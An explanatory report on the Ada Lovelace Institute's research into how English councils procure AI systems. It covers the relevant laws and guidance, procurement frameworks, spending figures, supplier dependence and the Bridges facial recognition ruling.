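# The Ada Lovelace Institute's research on how UK public bodies buy AI

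## How councils buy AI and what the Institute studied

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect society, published two linked papers on how councils in England buy AI. Councils are the local authorities that provide services such as adult social care, child protection and help for homeless people. Procurement is how a public body buys goods or services, from choosing a purchasing method to managing the contract. The Institute examined whether procurement helps councils buy AI that works and treats residents fairly. It concluded that councils were poorly equipped to buy such AI, because official guidance was confusing and staff often lacked the knowledge and bargaining power to test what suppliers told them. Its main proposal was a national taskforce.

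### The Institute and its interest in procurement

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, established the Institute in 2018. The foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* page lists eight founding partners, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The Institute has its own governing structure but remains legally part of the Nuffield Foundation, its main funder. Its *Our funders* page also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave the Institute a further two-year grant of $500,000.

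Councils are interested in AI largely because they are short of money. Some council budgets have halved since 2010, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024), the first of the two papers. Councils also issued more section 114 notices, in effect declarations of bankruptcy, in 2023 than in the 30 years before 2018. Demand for their services rose as their budgets shrank. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, argued that tools like ChatGPT could save public services billions of pounds.

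Most of these tools come from private companies, which have less incentive than public bodies to consider the effects on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *Procurement of AI and data-driven systems in local government*, gives this as the reason for studying procurement. Councils are more likely to buy AI than to build it, so procurement gives them a chance to question a company about a system before it affects residents.

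The Institute's earlier research on health, education and council data analytics had already pointed to procurement. Its associate director, Imogen Parker, wrote in *Buying AI* (2024), a Global Government Forum article with the same main title as the paper, that the Post Office Horizon scandal had focused the Institute's attention on how public bodies buy technology. A television drama had brought the scandal back to national prominence at the start of that year.

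### The failures that the papers cite

Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran the branches. Horizon was not AI. In her Global Government Forum article, Parker called it "essentially a set of networked tills" and argued that if the public sector could not ensure scrutiny and redress for such a simple system, it would struggle more with AI. The comparison is mainly relevant to what happens after a purchase, because the injustice grew from years of trust in a system that was already in use.

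The other examples are systems that sorted people by risk or need. The Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications, partly by nationality. Campaigners called it racist and brought a legal challenge, and the department dropped it in August 2020. North Tyneside Council's predictive system for checking benefit claims wrongly marked some low-risk claims as high-risk. Hackney Council piloted the Early Help Profiling System, which profiled families without their knowledge, and abandoned it because it "did not deliver expected benefits". The Metropolitan Police kept a Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of people the force linked to gangs. Critics objected that young Black men were over-represented in it, and the force has since retired it.

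The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes the harm in North Tyneside, in Hackney and at the Metropolitan Police to poor data and to algorithms that did not reflect reality. That explanation fits the benefit checks and the gangs matrix better than it fits Hackney, where the stated complaint was that the system did not produce results. Only two of the five systems belonged to councils. The cases are good evidence that public bodies have used faulty systems, but weaker evidence that better buying would have prevented this. To assess that, the Institute had to look at the rules for buyers and talk to the people involved.

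### The two papers

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the first paper, *Buying AI: Is the public sector equipped to procure technology in the public interest?*, on 1 October 2024, though its cover is dated September. Anna Studman was the lead author. The Institute also issued a press release with the paper, *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024).

Studman and her colleagues analysed 16 documents that bear on a council's purchase of AI, and took advice from people in central and local government on which to include. Four of the 16 are laws or legal duties, though for the Procurement Act 2023 the researchers used a government summary. One is a white paper on AI regulation, which places no obligations on councils. The other eleven are guidance, and four of those belong to a single collection on using AI in the public sector. The researchers picked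 out every term that concerned scrutiny of AI or benefit to the public, found more than 50, and sorted them into five themes:

- inequality and fairness
- transparency
- public engagement
- public benefit and social value
- impact assessments

The Institute finished the project before the general election of July 2024, so the government documents it studied all date from the Conservative administrations of 2010 to 2024.

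Analysing documents can establish what a council is able to look up, but not what happens when a member of staff with a deadline tries to apply it. For *Spending wisely: Redesigning the landscape for the procurement of AI in local government* (2024), Machirori and Studman therefore turned to people who buy, sell or regulate these systems. Mavis Machirori was the lead author. The paper's cover date is October 2024, but it came out on 14 November 2024, together with the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *UK Government should establish a national taskforce to urgently reform local government* (2024).

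The researchers interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations, including AI suppliers, regulators, academics, charities, and people with experience of local and central government. They then held a workshop for 17 people under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants discussed topics including why the social effects of AI are hard to measure and who should be responsible for fixing the problems. The researchers grouped their notes into challenges, opportunities and changes needed, and later tested their draft recommendations with officials from central and local government.

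This is a small base for conclusions about a country with more than 300 councils, and Machirori and Studman call it "a small piece of research". They report what "some" or "many" participants thought, without counts. Their acknowledgements name 19 participants but list only four with a council: two from Camden, one from Manchester and one from Barnsley. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that much of the testimony about councils came from outsiders who work with them. The interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

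Both papers focus on councils in England, although the Institute expects many of the findings to hold across the UK public sector. Neither paper concentrates on a single service area such as housing or social care. They cover a broad range of AI, from predictive analytics, which councils have used for years, to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Spending wisely* excludes systems that councils develop in-house and AI upgrades to software they already have.

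The exclusion of upgrades has become more important. The Open Contracting Partnership, which works on public procurement internationally, spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts across the United States, Europe and beyond. It reported in *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* that public bodies often get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships or new features in existing tools. Public bodies can acquire AI in these ways without a procurement team ever examining it.

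The same organisation published a practical guide called *Buying AI: Tools and Tips for Public Procurement* in late 2025. Readers can easily mistake it for the Institute's paper, but it has no connection with the Institute's study of English councils. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes the guide as a global handbook, with examples from Australia, the United States and Chile.

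### The stages of a purchase

Machirori and Studman set out an example roadmap for procurement with five stages, rejecting the idea that it is a single gateway at which a council approves or refuses a product. They consider the steps before and after the buying decision as important as the decision itself. In an invented case, a council receives more telephone enquiries than its staff can answer, and someone suggests an AI chatbot.

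**Problem definition** comes first. In this commissioning work, the council defines the need and decides what kind of service should meet it. The calls may be rising because letters about council tax are badly worded, in which case a chatbot would be an expensive solution. The roadmap includes subject specialists at this stage, along with IT staff, who know whether existing systems could support a new tool. Machirori and Studman suggest that residents can act as specialists too, since they use the service.

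**Routes to market** are the ways the council reaches a supplier. It can buy through a framework, a pre-arranged list of approved suppliers, or invite tenders, alone or with others. A supplier can also start the discussion. Some interviewees described companies that ignored the official routes and sold directly to council staff, which reduced scrutiny.

In **tool acquisition**, the council decides what sort of product it will get, mainly choosing between a commercial off-the-shelf product and a bespoke one. The roadmap also lists internal design and the "slipstreaming" of existing tools, which presumably means extending software already in use. The study itself, however, does not cover in-house systems or upgrades.

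**Procurement**, as the roadmap narrowly defines it, covers the contract, piloting and assessments. The council might try the chatbot on one type of enquiry, check whether it serves people with limited English as well as it serves others, and write the standard it expects into the contract. Anything the council will need later, such as access to records of the chatbot's answers, is easiest to secure at this stage.

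**Post-contract** work means checking outcomes, repeating the assessments and seeing whether the original problem has changed. This stage matters more for AI than for most purchases. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes two ways a system can go wrong after a sound purchase. In "model drift", its outputs get worse because the data it receives no longer matches the circumstances it learned from, as happened to many systems when the pandemic began. In "scope creep", staff begin to use it for a purpose that nobody assessed.

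Legislation and guidance apply at every stage, and councils must also balance the competing demands of economic value, efficiency, public benefit and innovation. Favouring one early on can limit a council's options later. If it uses a framework to save time, for example, it can choose only from the suppliers on that framework.

### How frameworks work

The Procurement Act 2023 defines a framework as a contract between a public body and one or more suppliers "that provides for the future award of contracts". The Government Commercial Agency's *What is a framework?* explains the usual process. Suppliers bid for places, and the agency, which runs many of the national frameworks, assesses the bids against published criteria. The successful suppliers accept standard terms, and a council can then order from any of them by signing a "call-off contract", a template to which it adds details such as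 quantities and dates. The council doesn't have to run a full tender, but it must still assess the risks itself and manage the supplier's performance.

A council may choose from the list with or without a competition. If there is more than one supplier, the council may lawfully award a contract without competition only if the framework sets out the core terms and an objective method of selection. The *Guidance on Frameworks* (2024), the official explanation of the Act, gives the example of a "taxi-rank" system in which suppliers take turns. A council can also use a framework that another council or a central buying body has set up.

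Most ordinary frameworks last up to four years and admit no new suppliers in that time, which is a drawback in a market that changes as fast as AI. The Act introduced the open framework, which can run for eight years and must reopen to new suppliers at least once in the first three years. The official guidance recommends it for expanding markets where new companies are likely to appear.

### The scale of spending

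*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), published by Tussell, a company that sells data on government contracts, counts 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion across the UK public sector between January 2018 and 12 October 2026. One supercomputing contract between the Met Office and Microsoft accounts for £1 billion of that. The growth is recent, with the value of contracts awarded rising from £424 million in 2023 to £1.18 billion in 2025, and passing £1.5 billion in 2026 by October. Buyers placed just over a third of the AI contracts through frameworks, compared with about a quarter of public contracts generally.

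These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. Piggott searched contract titles and descriptions for keywords and concedes that the definition is subjective. *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026), from the same company, put the 2025 figure at £699 million, little more than half of Piggott's. The figures also contain little information about councils. Blackpool is the only council among Piggott's ten largest buyers, with £300 million, but the construction company Hochtief appears among the suppliers with exactly the same sum, so this looks like a building project rather than a software purchase.

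Many AI purchases involve no competition. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reported that public bodies had signed more than 280 such deals since Labour came to power in 2024. Good Law Project, a campaign group, presents the number as a scandal, but it also says the law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. For councils, the duty to hold a competition starts at a contract value of £207,720. A licence for an off-the-shelf chatbot can easily cost less than that, but the council must still meet its duties under equality and data protection law when it buys one.

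## What the law and official guidance tell a council to do

A council that buys AI must follow at least four laws, none specific to AI. The Procurement Act 2023 governs the purchase. The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 requires the council to consider wider benefits to its area, while equality law and data protection law protect the people a product affects. Government departments, regulators and the Local Government Association, which represents councils, have also published a good deal of guidance, most of it optional. In *Buying AI*, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the 16 documents it reviewed did not give councils a clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest.

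### What the four laws require

Section 12 of the Procurement Act 2023 lists four objectives to which a council "must have regard": value for money, public benefit, sharing information about its decisions, and integrity. The council has to consider these objectives but does not have to achieve them. The Cabinet Office explains in *Covered Procurement Objectives* (2025) that a council must give each objective "genuine attention and thought", and that none overrides the others. The council must also treat suppliers equally, not just consider doing so. These duties continue after the council signs the contract, because the Act defines procurement to include managing a contract.

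The Procurement Act 2023 covers public purchases of goods, services and works, including the AI products a council buys, but it has no rules made specifically for AI, such as a compulsory test for bias. Machirori and Studman write in *Spending wisely* that the Act "does not cover the procurement of AI", which is wrong if read literally. They probably meant that it lacks AI-specific rules, since they go straight on to the need for AI-specific guidance. A more practical limit is that the section 12 objectives apply only to contracts above a certain value, so a council can buy a cheap chatbot licence without having to consider public benefit under that section.

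The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 requires a council, before it begins buying services, to consider how they might improve the economic, social and environmental well-being of its area, and whether to consult anyone about this. Replying to a supplier's unsolicited offer counts as beginning a purchase, so the council should consider both questions before it replies.

The duty in the Social Value Act does not apply, however, when a council orders from a framework, because the Act places the duty on the body that sets up the framework. Public bodies place many of their AI contracts through frameworks, but the Institute's paper does not mention this exemption. Where the duty does apply, a purchase remains valid even if the council breaches it.

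The Public Sector Equality Duty (PSED), part of the Equality Act 2010, requires a council to have due regard to eliminating discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity and fostering good relations between groups. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, the duty applies throughout the procurement cycle, although buyers tend to concentrate on the start. A council cannot pass the duty to a supplier, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in the Bridges case on police facial recognition.

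UK GDPR, the main data protection law, applies whenever a product handles personal data. A council must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It usually remains the "controller", the body with the main legal responsibility for the data, even if the supplier runs the system. For that reason, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, tells buyers they must choose an AI service that lets people exercise their rights. The PSED and UK GDPR cover free pilots and software upgrades that bypass the procurement team.

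### Telling duties from guidance

The Ada Lovelace Institute found it "sometimes difficult to differentiate between legal obligations and best practice" in the documents. Its own paper appears to confuse the two. It attributes to the Social Value Act a passage saying that consultation matters most for services citizens use directly and less for "back office" services. Section 1 of the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, which contains the duty, has no such passage. A page later, the paper attributes the "back office" wording to a Cabinet Office policy note about the Act, which is a more likely source.

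Much of the guidance was not written for councils. The document closest to their needs is the Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which covers a purchase from planning to contract management. Its stated audience is central government departments, though other public bodies "may also follow" it. Councils are not legally required to follow the guidelines, but they must still meet their duties under equality and data protection law.

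### More than 50 terms in five themes

The Ada Lovelace Institute sorted more than 50 terms into five themes, with 14 terms relating to fairness and eight to transparency. Government departments and regulators sometimes used these terms interchangeably, and defined some better than others. A council might want a purchase to result in fairness and public benefit, and can use transparency, public engagement and impact assessments to achieve them.

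The documents also disagree about what AI is. The government's 2023 white paper on regulation defines AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, meaning that a system learns from data and can act without continuous human control. *Understanding artificial intelligence*, an official guide, defines AI more broadly, to include any digital system that performs tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". Two passages in the Institute's appendix contradict each other. According to one guide, AI "cannot infer", but according to the white paper, AI systems work by inferring patterns and can develop kinds of inference that their programmers did not foresee.

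An officer could reasonably be unsure whether a simple risk score counts as AI, and therefore which guidance to read. This uncertainty matters less for the council's legal position, because its duties under the four laws are the same whether or not the product is called AI.

**Fairness** means different things in different laws. The PSED concerns equality between groups with protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability. UK GDPR concerns whether the council handles people's data fairly. Suppliers may also use the word in a technical sense, for audits that compare a model's results for different groups. A product could pass that audit and still use data in ways residents would never expect, so a supplier's assurance that it is "fair" doesn't answer either legal question. The Institute's main complaint is that the documents contain little on how to make suppliers examine fairness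 or hold them to account for it.

**Transparency** has three meanings. In procurement law, it mostly means that suppliers should understand the competition and the public should be able to see how a council spends money. In guidance on data and AI, it means that staff and residents should be able to understand the product. Under the PSED, it is about results, since councils must publish equality information at least once a year. A council could publish every notice the Procurement Act requires and still be unable to tell a resident why a system had marked her as high-risk.

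**Public engagement** has the weakest legal backing, because a council need only consider whether to consult. The Cabinet Office's note suggests that consultation is less relevant to back-office services but does not define them, and AI makes them harder to distinguish from other services. A tool that summarises social workers' case notes has no contact with residents, but a mistake in a summary could affect a decision about a family. Most of the documents provide for public involvement only once a service is running or something has gone wrong. The ICO, however, recommends citizens' juries and focus groups to find risks of unfairness.

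The Local Government Association's toolkit measures **social value** using a national list of themes, outputs and measures, and gives each measure a notional value in pounds so that councils can compare bids. It also passes on a recommendation to give social value 10–20% of the marks. A supplier can earn those marks by offering work placements or giving talks in schools, which have no bearing on how its product affects residents.

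The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests expanding the definition of social value to include the effects of the technology itself. The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 arguably includes them already, since it first requires a council to consider how "what is proposed to be procured" might improve its area. A better scoring method would therefore help more than changing the law.

**Impact assessments** come in three kinds. A DPIA examines risks from the use of personal data. An equality impact assessment (EIA) predicts how a purchase will affect people with protected characteristics. An algorithmic impact assessment, which UK law does not require, looks more broadly at how a system may affect people. The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* recommends a version that covers issues such as data quality, bias, unintended consequences and lifetime cost, with "go/no go" points at which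 the buyer can stop.

The Institute objects that no document makes clear which assessment should take priority, and warns that too many assessments could overload councils. The assessments differ in legal force. A council must complete a DPIA when the risk is high, it can use an EIA to show that it has complied with the PSED, and the algorithmic assessment is voluntary. The Office for AI also suggests DPIAs and EIAs as a starting point for the wider study. A council short of time can work out a rough order of priority from this.

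### Example: a monitor that predicts falls

The Ada Lovelace Institute briefly mentions a device that monitors older people remotely and predicts their risk of falling. The Institute argues that a council might see social value in the device when buying it, but later find that it has become "a tool for over-surveillance". Tracing such a purchase through the five stages of Machirori and Studman's roadmap makes it easier to see where each duty applies.

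At the problem definition stage, the council knows only that too many older people are falling at home. It must have due regard to equality, since age and disability are protected characteristics. If it expects to buy a monitoring service, it must also consider the benefit to its area and whether to consult. The documents leave the council to decide whether grab rails or more home visits would prevent more falls, and whether to ask older residents how they feel about being monitored. If it asks them, under the Cabinet Office's note it should do so online where possible, bearing in mind that some people are not used to modern IT.

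The council's duties depend on how it buys and on the size of the contract. All four laws apply to a large contract that the council puts out to open competition. If the council orders the monitor from a framework, it has no duty under the Social Value Act. If the contract is small enough, the section 12 objectives don't apply either, which leaves equality and data protection law.

Data protection becomes more pressing when the council chooses the tool, because a camera records far more of a person's private life than a motion sensor does. The ICO expects buyers to check that a system uses no more personal data than it needs, and the Office for AI encourages tenders that favour less intrusive methods. Neither specifies how much accuracy a council should give up for privacy. The council also needs to know whose data the supplier used to train the model, because one trained on fairly mobile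 people might be unreliable for wheelchair users.

At the procurement stage, the council can put its equality requirements into the contract. The EHRC gives the example of a police force that requires a facial recognition supplier to demonstrate equal accuracy for ethnic minorities, women and other protected groups. A council could require similar evidence about fall detection, but it would have to decide for itself how many missed falls or false alarms to accept. Continuous monitoring of vulnerable people at home is very likely to count as high-risk, so the council must finish a DPIA before the device collects anyone's data.

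The surveillance that worries the Institute would begin after the contract is in place. Through scope creep, staff might start using the monitor to check what time a resident gets up or whether a care worker arrived on time. The PSED still applies, and so do the section 12 objectives if the contract is large enough. A new use of the data may also call for reviewing the DPIA. But the council has to set its own review dates and judge when helpful monitoring has become excessive.

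### How strong the document analysis is

A count of terms can show that official vocabulary is inconsistent, but not that any council made a worse purchase because of it. The count is hard to repeat because the Institute's appendix contains excerpts from the documents rather than a list of the terms. Some excerpts are also loosely sorted. For instance, a passage about a new tendering procedure in the Procurement Act appears under inequality and fairness, though it concerns competition between suppliers rather than the treatment of residents.

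Maximising public benefit is one of the four objectives in section 12 of the Procurement Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute relied on a summary of the Act and seems to have underrated it. The Institute describes social value as a legal obligation and public benefit as a term found mainly in guidance on technology, although its appendix quotes the summary's line about maximising public benefit.

The Institute's 16 documents leave out the EHRC's guidance on procuring and commissioning AI for public services, which would have been an obvious choice. The guidance is in the reading list of *PPN 017* (2025), a government procurement policy note.

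The main finding has some independent support. In March 2025 the Government Digital Service, the central government team responsible for digital services, said it had talked to teams across government about data ethics. UKAuthority's *GDS to update Data Ethics Framework* (2025) quotes its conclusion that "the volume and variety of guidance" and poor signposting caused difficulty. The law firm Capsticks wrote in *Procurement in AI* (2025) that the Institute's findings were unlikely to be "news" to people who work in councils.

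Some of Machirori and Studman's interviewees said that because definitions were unclear, buyers without AI expertise had to work out for themselves which technology they needed. Others feared that councils could breach equality or data protection law because they could not measure what a system did.

### What has changed since 2024

The biggest change is that the Procurement Act is now in force for purchases that began on or after 24 February 2025. The Institute had expected it to start in October 2024. Councils must now have regard to public benefit in larger contracts, including orders from frameworks that public bodies set up under the new rules. In *Social value under the Procurement Act 2023*, Lancashire County Council calls this "a major shift" from the Social Value Act, under which councils only had to "consider" social value. That may overstate the change, since a duty to have regard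 to an objective is still a duty to think about it.

The Act also lacks the definition of "public benefit" that the Institute wanted. The Cabinet Office explains in *Covered Procurement Objectives* that the Act leaves the term undefined to allow flexibility. This may be sensible for a law that covers everything from school taxis to software, but it leaves each council to decide what benefit it should expect from AI.

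The government has also replaced the Data Ethics Framework, one of the 16 documents. In March 2025 the Government Digital Service set out to merge existing guidance where possible, according to Think Digital Partners' *GDS updating Data Ethics Framework* (2025). The new *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, published in December with a self-assessment tool, covers data, automated decisions and AI together, and explicitly includes procurement. This broader coverage partly addresses the Institute's complaint that official guidance did not always connect AI with data ethics.

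In February 2025 the government added to this guidance with an AI Playbook for departments and other public sector organisations. GDS's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) describes it as accessible technical guidance. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* has ten principles for using AI safely and effectively. It replaced the *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, but that framework was not among the 16 documents the Institute had reviewed, so the number of documents the Institute had found confusing did not fall. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins considers that there are still few mechanisms to enforce the Playbook's ethical principles.

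*PPN 017*, also from February 2025, replaced a 2024 note on AI in procurement that the Institute had not included either. The replacement updates the terminology to match the new Act without changing policy, and still directs buyers to the 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* and other older guides. The Institute's paper also discusses a document outside the 16, the National Procurement Policy Statement, which sets the government's priorities for public buying. The Institute expected the statement to take effect in October 2024, but it quotes a 2021 edition on buyers not having to accept the lowest bid.

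The most useful part of *PPN 017* for a council is its sample questions for suppliers. Much of the note is about companies that use AI to write their bids. The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote in *Did you use AI to write this tender?* that the crucial concern of the 2024 version seemed to be false statements generated by AI. But one of the sample questions is whether the product or service itself uses AI. Asking it could uncover AI in purchases that nobody thinks of as AI, such as a video-conferencing system that transcribes meetings and might use the recordings to train other models. The note binds only central government, so councils can choose whether to ask the question. Buyers are not supposed to score the answer, and a council that asks will still need someone who can tell whether the answer is complete.

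## Why councils struggle to judge AI products and hold suppliers to account

Councils often rely on suppliers' claims about AI products because they have few ways to check them. Machirori and Studman traced this dependence to five problems raised in their interviews and workshop: confusing rules, poor data and infrastructure, uncertainty about the technology, unequal expertise, and a market that favours large suppliers. The confusing rules make the other four worse, because staff who are unsure what the law requires are also unsure what evidence to request.

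These problems can reinforce one another. Interviewees described teams that bought AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and keep up. Such a team has little time to examine its own data or question a supplier, and may sign a contract that makes it even more dependent on that supplier.

### Poor data and old systems

An AI product needs reliable records. Council staff may have to organise their data, put it into a standard format and link records from different services, and councils do not always have the money for this. A product that did well in a supplier's demonstration may therefore do badly on a council's incomplete records. If most of the gaps concern one group of residents, that group is likely to get the worst results.

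Poor records also make harm harder to notice. Many participants said that councils sometimes lacked the capacity to record whom an AI service had affected, or how. A council might not know that some residents had lost access to help.

A council may discover after signing a contract that it must upgrade its old computer systems before the new product will work with them, or that staff need training nobody budgeted for. Machirori and Studman found that this could happen when procurement teams did not consult people who knew the service. They give no figures for these costs.

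Suppliers sometimes need a council's data to design a product or train its model, and may receive it during procurement. Participants said councils did not always know whether the data would create new value for the supplier, which made it hard to judge what the contract was worth. Councils also did not always know whether they would get the data back, along with any new data the product generated, or would have to pay later for insights drawn from it.

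A council might give a company ten years of social care records to train a model that predicts falls. If the company sells the improved model to other councils, the first council's records were part of what it gave in the deal, but nobody agreed what they were worth. If the council later wants to change supplier, it may lose the model and have to start again. Data protection law limits what the company may do with personal records, but it does not set their value or settle who owns the model.

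### What suppliers keep to themselves

A procurement team may want to know how a supplier designed a product and what data it was trained on, to judge whether the product will suit local residents. Participants said such requests were difficult because suppliers raised intellectual property concerns. Machirori and Studman add that council staff often do not know exactly what to ask for, which leads to a blanket refusal. A narrower request, such as one for error rates by age group, might be more successful. But many buyers lack the skills to interpret even the technical information that suppliers already include in their bids, so disclosure alone would not be enough.

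Once the product is in use, frontline staff who don't know how it reaches its results may be unable to explain them to the people affected.

Councils can find it hard to learn from each other's experience because information about who uses AI, and how well it works, tends to stay inside each organisation. Participants said some suppliers took advantage of this by exaggerating how widely used and successful their products were. Fear of a failed innovation also makes councils more cautious about using AI, and those that have relied on a supplier's claims find it harder to tell others when the claims prove false.

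### Unequal expertise

The public sector is short of data analysts, and training existing staff is expensive. Yet councils do not always use the experts they have. Some participants in data governance and digital roles said colleagues left them out of discussions about what to buy, or consulted them only after deciding. By then a specialist can help install the product but has little chance of changing what the council asks for.

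Central government has the same problem. *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that departments sometimes involved their chief digital and information officers only after approving a business case or signing a contract. When specialists added requirements they considered essential to a system's upkeep, commercial teams could remove those requirements as "savings". More training for buyers would not fix this, because the departments already employed people with the necessary knowledge.

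Councils also lack expertise in evaluating AI after they have bought it, so they increasingly leave the evaluation to suppliers, who end up "marking their own homework". A supplier can choose measures that make its product look good. For example, the maker of a fall monitor might report how quickly the device sends alerts, even though the council most needs to know how many falls it misses.

Staff who lack the expertise to foresee how a product might fail are also unlikely to demand the contract terms they would need if it did. Some participants said this had left councils locked into contracts that might not be producing the results they wanted.

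### A market that favours large suppliers

Frameworks are meant to make buying easier, but participants said they could also reduce a council's choice. Central government frameworks in particular tend to have a fairly high minimum value for bids, which shuts out smaller companies. Machirori and Studman do not name the frameworks or give the minimum, so their claim is hard to check. Some local government participants thought smaller, local suppliers might offer more social value. That is plausible, but the researchers did not compare the results of buying from large and small companies.

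Buyers and suppliers said it was unclear how thoroughly frameworks vetted companies or their AI products. A place on a framework shows that a company met the criteria for joining, but it doesn't necessarily show that, for example, the company's fall monitor works for wheelchair users.

The company on the procurement framework may be a reseller rather than the developer. If a council asks how the developer trained a model, the question may have to pass through several companies, and the answer can become less accurate as it is passed back. It is also harder to work out who is responsible, because the council normally has a contract only with the reseller, which may know little more about the model than the council does.

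Participants linked the power of large suppliers to unfair clauses and long contracts that councils struggled to leave. Even without such terms, a council that switches supplier may have to move its data, connect the new product to its other systems and retrain its staff. The National Audit Office describes a similar difficulty with cloud computing, where three companies have more than 60% of the world market and moving between them can be disruptive. The public sector spends at least £14 billion a year on digital technology, but central government had just 15 people managing relationships with its 19 largest digital suppliers, and a single council has far less bargaining power than central government.

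Councils and other public bodies could gain bargaining power by buying together, but they often do not. A January 2025 government review found that the public sector took a "fragmented" approach to buying technology and failed to "realise the value of its buying power" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers*, 2025).

### How far the evidence goes

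Machirori and Studman interviewed a small group and did not follow any purchase from start to finish, so they can't establish whether a council would have bought something else if it had received the information suppliers withhold. They also don't name the products or contracts behind these complaints, so readers can't compare a participant's account with the supplier's.

The National Audit Office had more evidence, including its earlier investigations of particular programmes. In five large digital programmes, the government's commercial approach contributed to delays totalling at least 29 years and cost increases of more than £3 billion. These were national systems such as Universal Credit and the emergency services' communications network, and the study excluded simpler technology purchases. The National Audit Office considers most of the lessons relevant to the wider public sector, but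 it did not audit individual departments' procurement for the report, which also drew on interviews with senior officials and large suppliers.

The two studies may not be fully independent, because Jerry Fishenden is named among the Institute's participants and reviewers and the same name appears in the National Audit Office's study team. The later report adds evidence that late consultation and weak contract management are widespread problems in government, but it does not measure them in councils.

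### The Bridges case

A court case about the police shows what can happen when a public body relies on a supplier's assurances. South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The system compared faces in a crowd with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, and the overwhelming majority belonged to people not on the list.

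Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras on two occasions. He challenged the police in court, arguing among other things that they had not considered whether the software might produce more matches for women and people from ethnic minorities. The Divisional Court rejected his claim in 2019. The following year he won on three of his five grounds of appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). Those three grounds concerned privacy, a deficient data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the public sector equality duty (PSED).

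Bridges relied on evidence from Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Jain explained that facial recognition can make more mistakes with a particular group if the faces used to train it are unbalanced. He had no access to the training data, so he could not tell whether this software was biased, and he said the police could not tell either.

A manager from the supplier's group, NEC, replied that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release its exact make-up, size or sources, which he described as commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal pointed out that the police had obtained his statement only in response to the legal challenge.

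In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the Court of Appeal declined to decide which witness was right. It ruled against the police because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but it did not excuse the police from a duty they could not delegate. The court noted that a public body that lacks the information it needs to consider equality properly has a duty to acquire it.

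The court found no clear evidence that the software was biased. But the PSED governs how a public body reaches a decision, so a council could break the law even with a fair product if it had not made reasonable enquiries. The duty also applies to pilots. The Court of Appeal said that, if anything, it was more important to obtain the information before or during a pilot.

The ruling leaves councils in a difficult position because they must meet a duty using evidence that their suppliers hold. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the decision as guidance on how to divide the burden of testing an algorithm between the government and the person it affects, but that division leaves out the supplier. Although Bridges could use the PSED against the police, the police could not use it to make NEC hand over its data.

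The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in its first paper that the supplier, NEC, should have given the police its datasets to check for bias. This goes further than the court, which did not say that NEC had to disclose anything and left open the possibility of independent verification. An outside auditor could perhaps examine the data under a confidentiality agreement, or test the finished product on people from different groups.

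Either approach costs money, and auditing the data requires the supplier's cooperation. A council can make cooperation a condition of the purchase and reject companies that refuse, but this works only if it asks before signing and has other suppliers to choose from. Late consultation and a narrow market can therefore also become legal problems.

### Remedies when a supplier breaks a contract

Under ordinary contract law, a council can claim compensation for losses caused by a supplier's breach and can end the contract if the breach is serious enough. The contract itself can add quicker remedies, such as lower payments for poor service. Machirori and Studman's statement that suppliers "hold no accountability" if they fail to keep their side of a contract is therefore wrong if taken literally. They blame impractical laws and guidance. Participants made the weaker claim that councils had little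 clarity about what to do when a product did not work as intended.

One reason is that a supplier can meet its contract even if its product works poorly. If a contract requires only a device that "uses AI to detect falls", and the device misses a third of them, the supplier may still have delivered what it agreed to. To bring a strong claim, the council needs a contract that sets a standard of accuracy and gives it access to the records that would prove a failure. An inexperienced team may not think to ask for these terms, and a powerful supplier may refuse them.

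Participants also wanted to know how regulators such as the ICO and the EHRC could help councils seek compensation, but recovering money under a commercial contract is not those regulators' job.

The Procurement Act 2023, which came into force after the interviews, includes rules on supplier performance. Under *Guidance: Key Performance Indicators* (2025), a council must normally set at least three performance indicators before signing a contract worth more than £5 million. It must assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish ratings for the three most important. A council buying a fall monitor could use the number of missed falls as an indicator. The Act's court remedies do not help a council with a failing product because, according to *Module 8*, a government training document, they exist for suppliers whose rights a public body has breached.

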